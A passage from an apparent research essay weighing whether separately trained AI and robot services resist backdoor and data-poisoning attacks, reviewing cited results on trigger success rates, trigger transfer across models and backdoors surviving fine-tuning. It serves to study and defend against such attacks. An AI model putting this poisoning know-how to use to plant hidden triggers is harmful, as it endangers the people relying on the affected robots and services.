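The researchers don't report how models without the backdoor performed from the altered starting position, so the unfamiliar start may have caused some of the failures. The results were also weaker in simulation. On LIBERO-Long, the reported attack success was 45.7 percent for ACT and 43.2 percent for Diffusion Policy, but both models failed more than half of their ordinary trials. If attack success means the failure rate with the trigger, as the researchers define it, the trigger didn't make either model fail more often.

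The real-world results show that small models are vulnerable to the attack, but they don't measure its spread across tasks, because every task had poisoned data. Guo and colleagues describe a separate dataset for each task but don't specify whether each task had its own model. If the models were separate, poisoning only the drawer data would harm only the drawer model. If one model handled all five tasks, the outcome would be harder to predict, because a backdoor stayed within the poisoned tasks in Zhou, Xiao and colleagues' experiment but spread well beyond them in Huang and colleagues'.

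Separate weights give little protection against an attacker who can poison every model's training data. Guo and colleagues optimised the starting position on one model and then used it against others, and the attack succeeded 89 to 90.3 percent of the time, whichever model they had optimised it on. The backdoor also worked in ACT and Diffusion Policy models trained from scratch, so the models don't need to share a pretrained base. If five companies trained different models on the same poisoned dataset, one trigger could work on all of them.

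To measure how much separation helps, researchers would have to train one generalist and several specialists on the same tasks, attack both in the same way and compare the damage. Lu and colleagues came fairly close to this test when they found that their patch did more damage to a jointly trained model than to four separate ones. But those four were derived from the same earlier model, and a patch is a different kind of attack from poisoned data.

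### Shared components and suppliers

Companies that sell separate services have strong reasons to build them from common parts. Sharing a better part can make every service more reliable, but it also creates a common point of failure. Suppose ten robot services each fail 1 percent of the time from causes specific to that service. If each also has its own vision component that fails 0.5 percent of the time, each service fails about 1.5 percent of the time, and all ten almost never fail together. If they all use one better vision component that fails 0.1 percent of the time, each service fails only about 1.1 percent of the time, but all ten fail together at least 0.1 percent of the time.

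Such dependencies also limit the value of being able to switch off one service. If the company turns off the vision component after finding a backdoor in it, all ten robots stop. To keep them running, the company needs a second vision component, and an older version of the first might have the same backdoor. A translation service at the end of a chain is easier to switch off, because nothing else depends on it.

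A shared base model is a less visible dependency. Services that look separate to a customer may be fine-tuned copies of one model, and a backdoor such as INFUSE can survive the fine-tuning. The provider may not know which model its service is derived from either, as the cases of the Google and Writer models suggest. Companies could disclose the base models, data suppliers and vision components they use, so that customers can at least see which services are likely to fail together.

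### What separate training costs

Services built from scratch avoid these dependencies but lose what they could have learned from other tasks. Drexler himself gives an example. Children seldom chase balls onto the road but often chase them on playgrounds, so a driving system trained only on roads may predict their behavior poorly. Excluding playground data would protect the system from bad data of that kind but would also make it drive worse.

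Training systems separately can lower their success rates enough to outweigh the benefit of independent failures. Without data from other robots, OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 76.3 to 45.6 percent. If two specialists each succeeded 45.6 percent of the time and failed independently, both would fail 29.6 percent of the time. A generalist with a 76.3 percent success rate on each task would fail at both at most 23.7 percent of the time, even if its failures were perfectly correlated.

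With easier tasks and enough data for each, separate models can fail together less often than a joint model. Without a patch in view, Lu and colleagues' separate models succeeded in 97 percent of trials and their joint model in 98.25 percent. Two tasks on separate models would both fail 0.09 percent of the time if their failures were independent, compared with 1.75 percent for the joint model if its failures were perfectly correlated.
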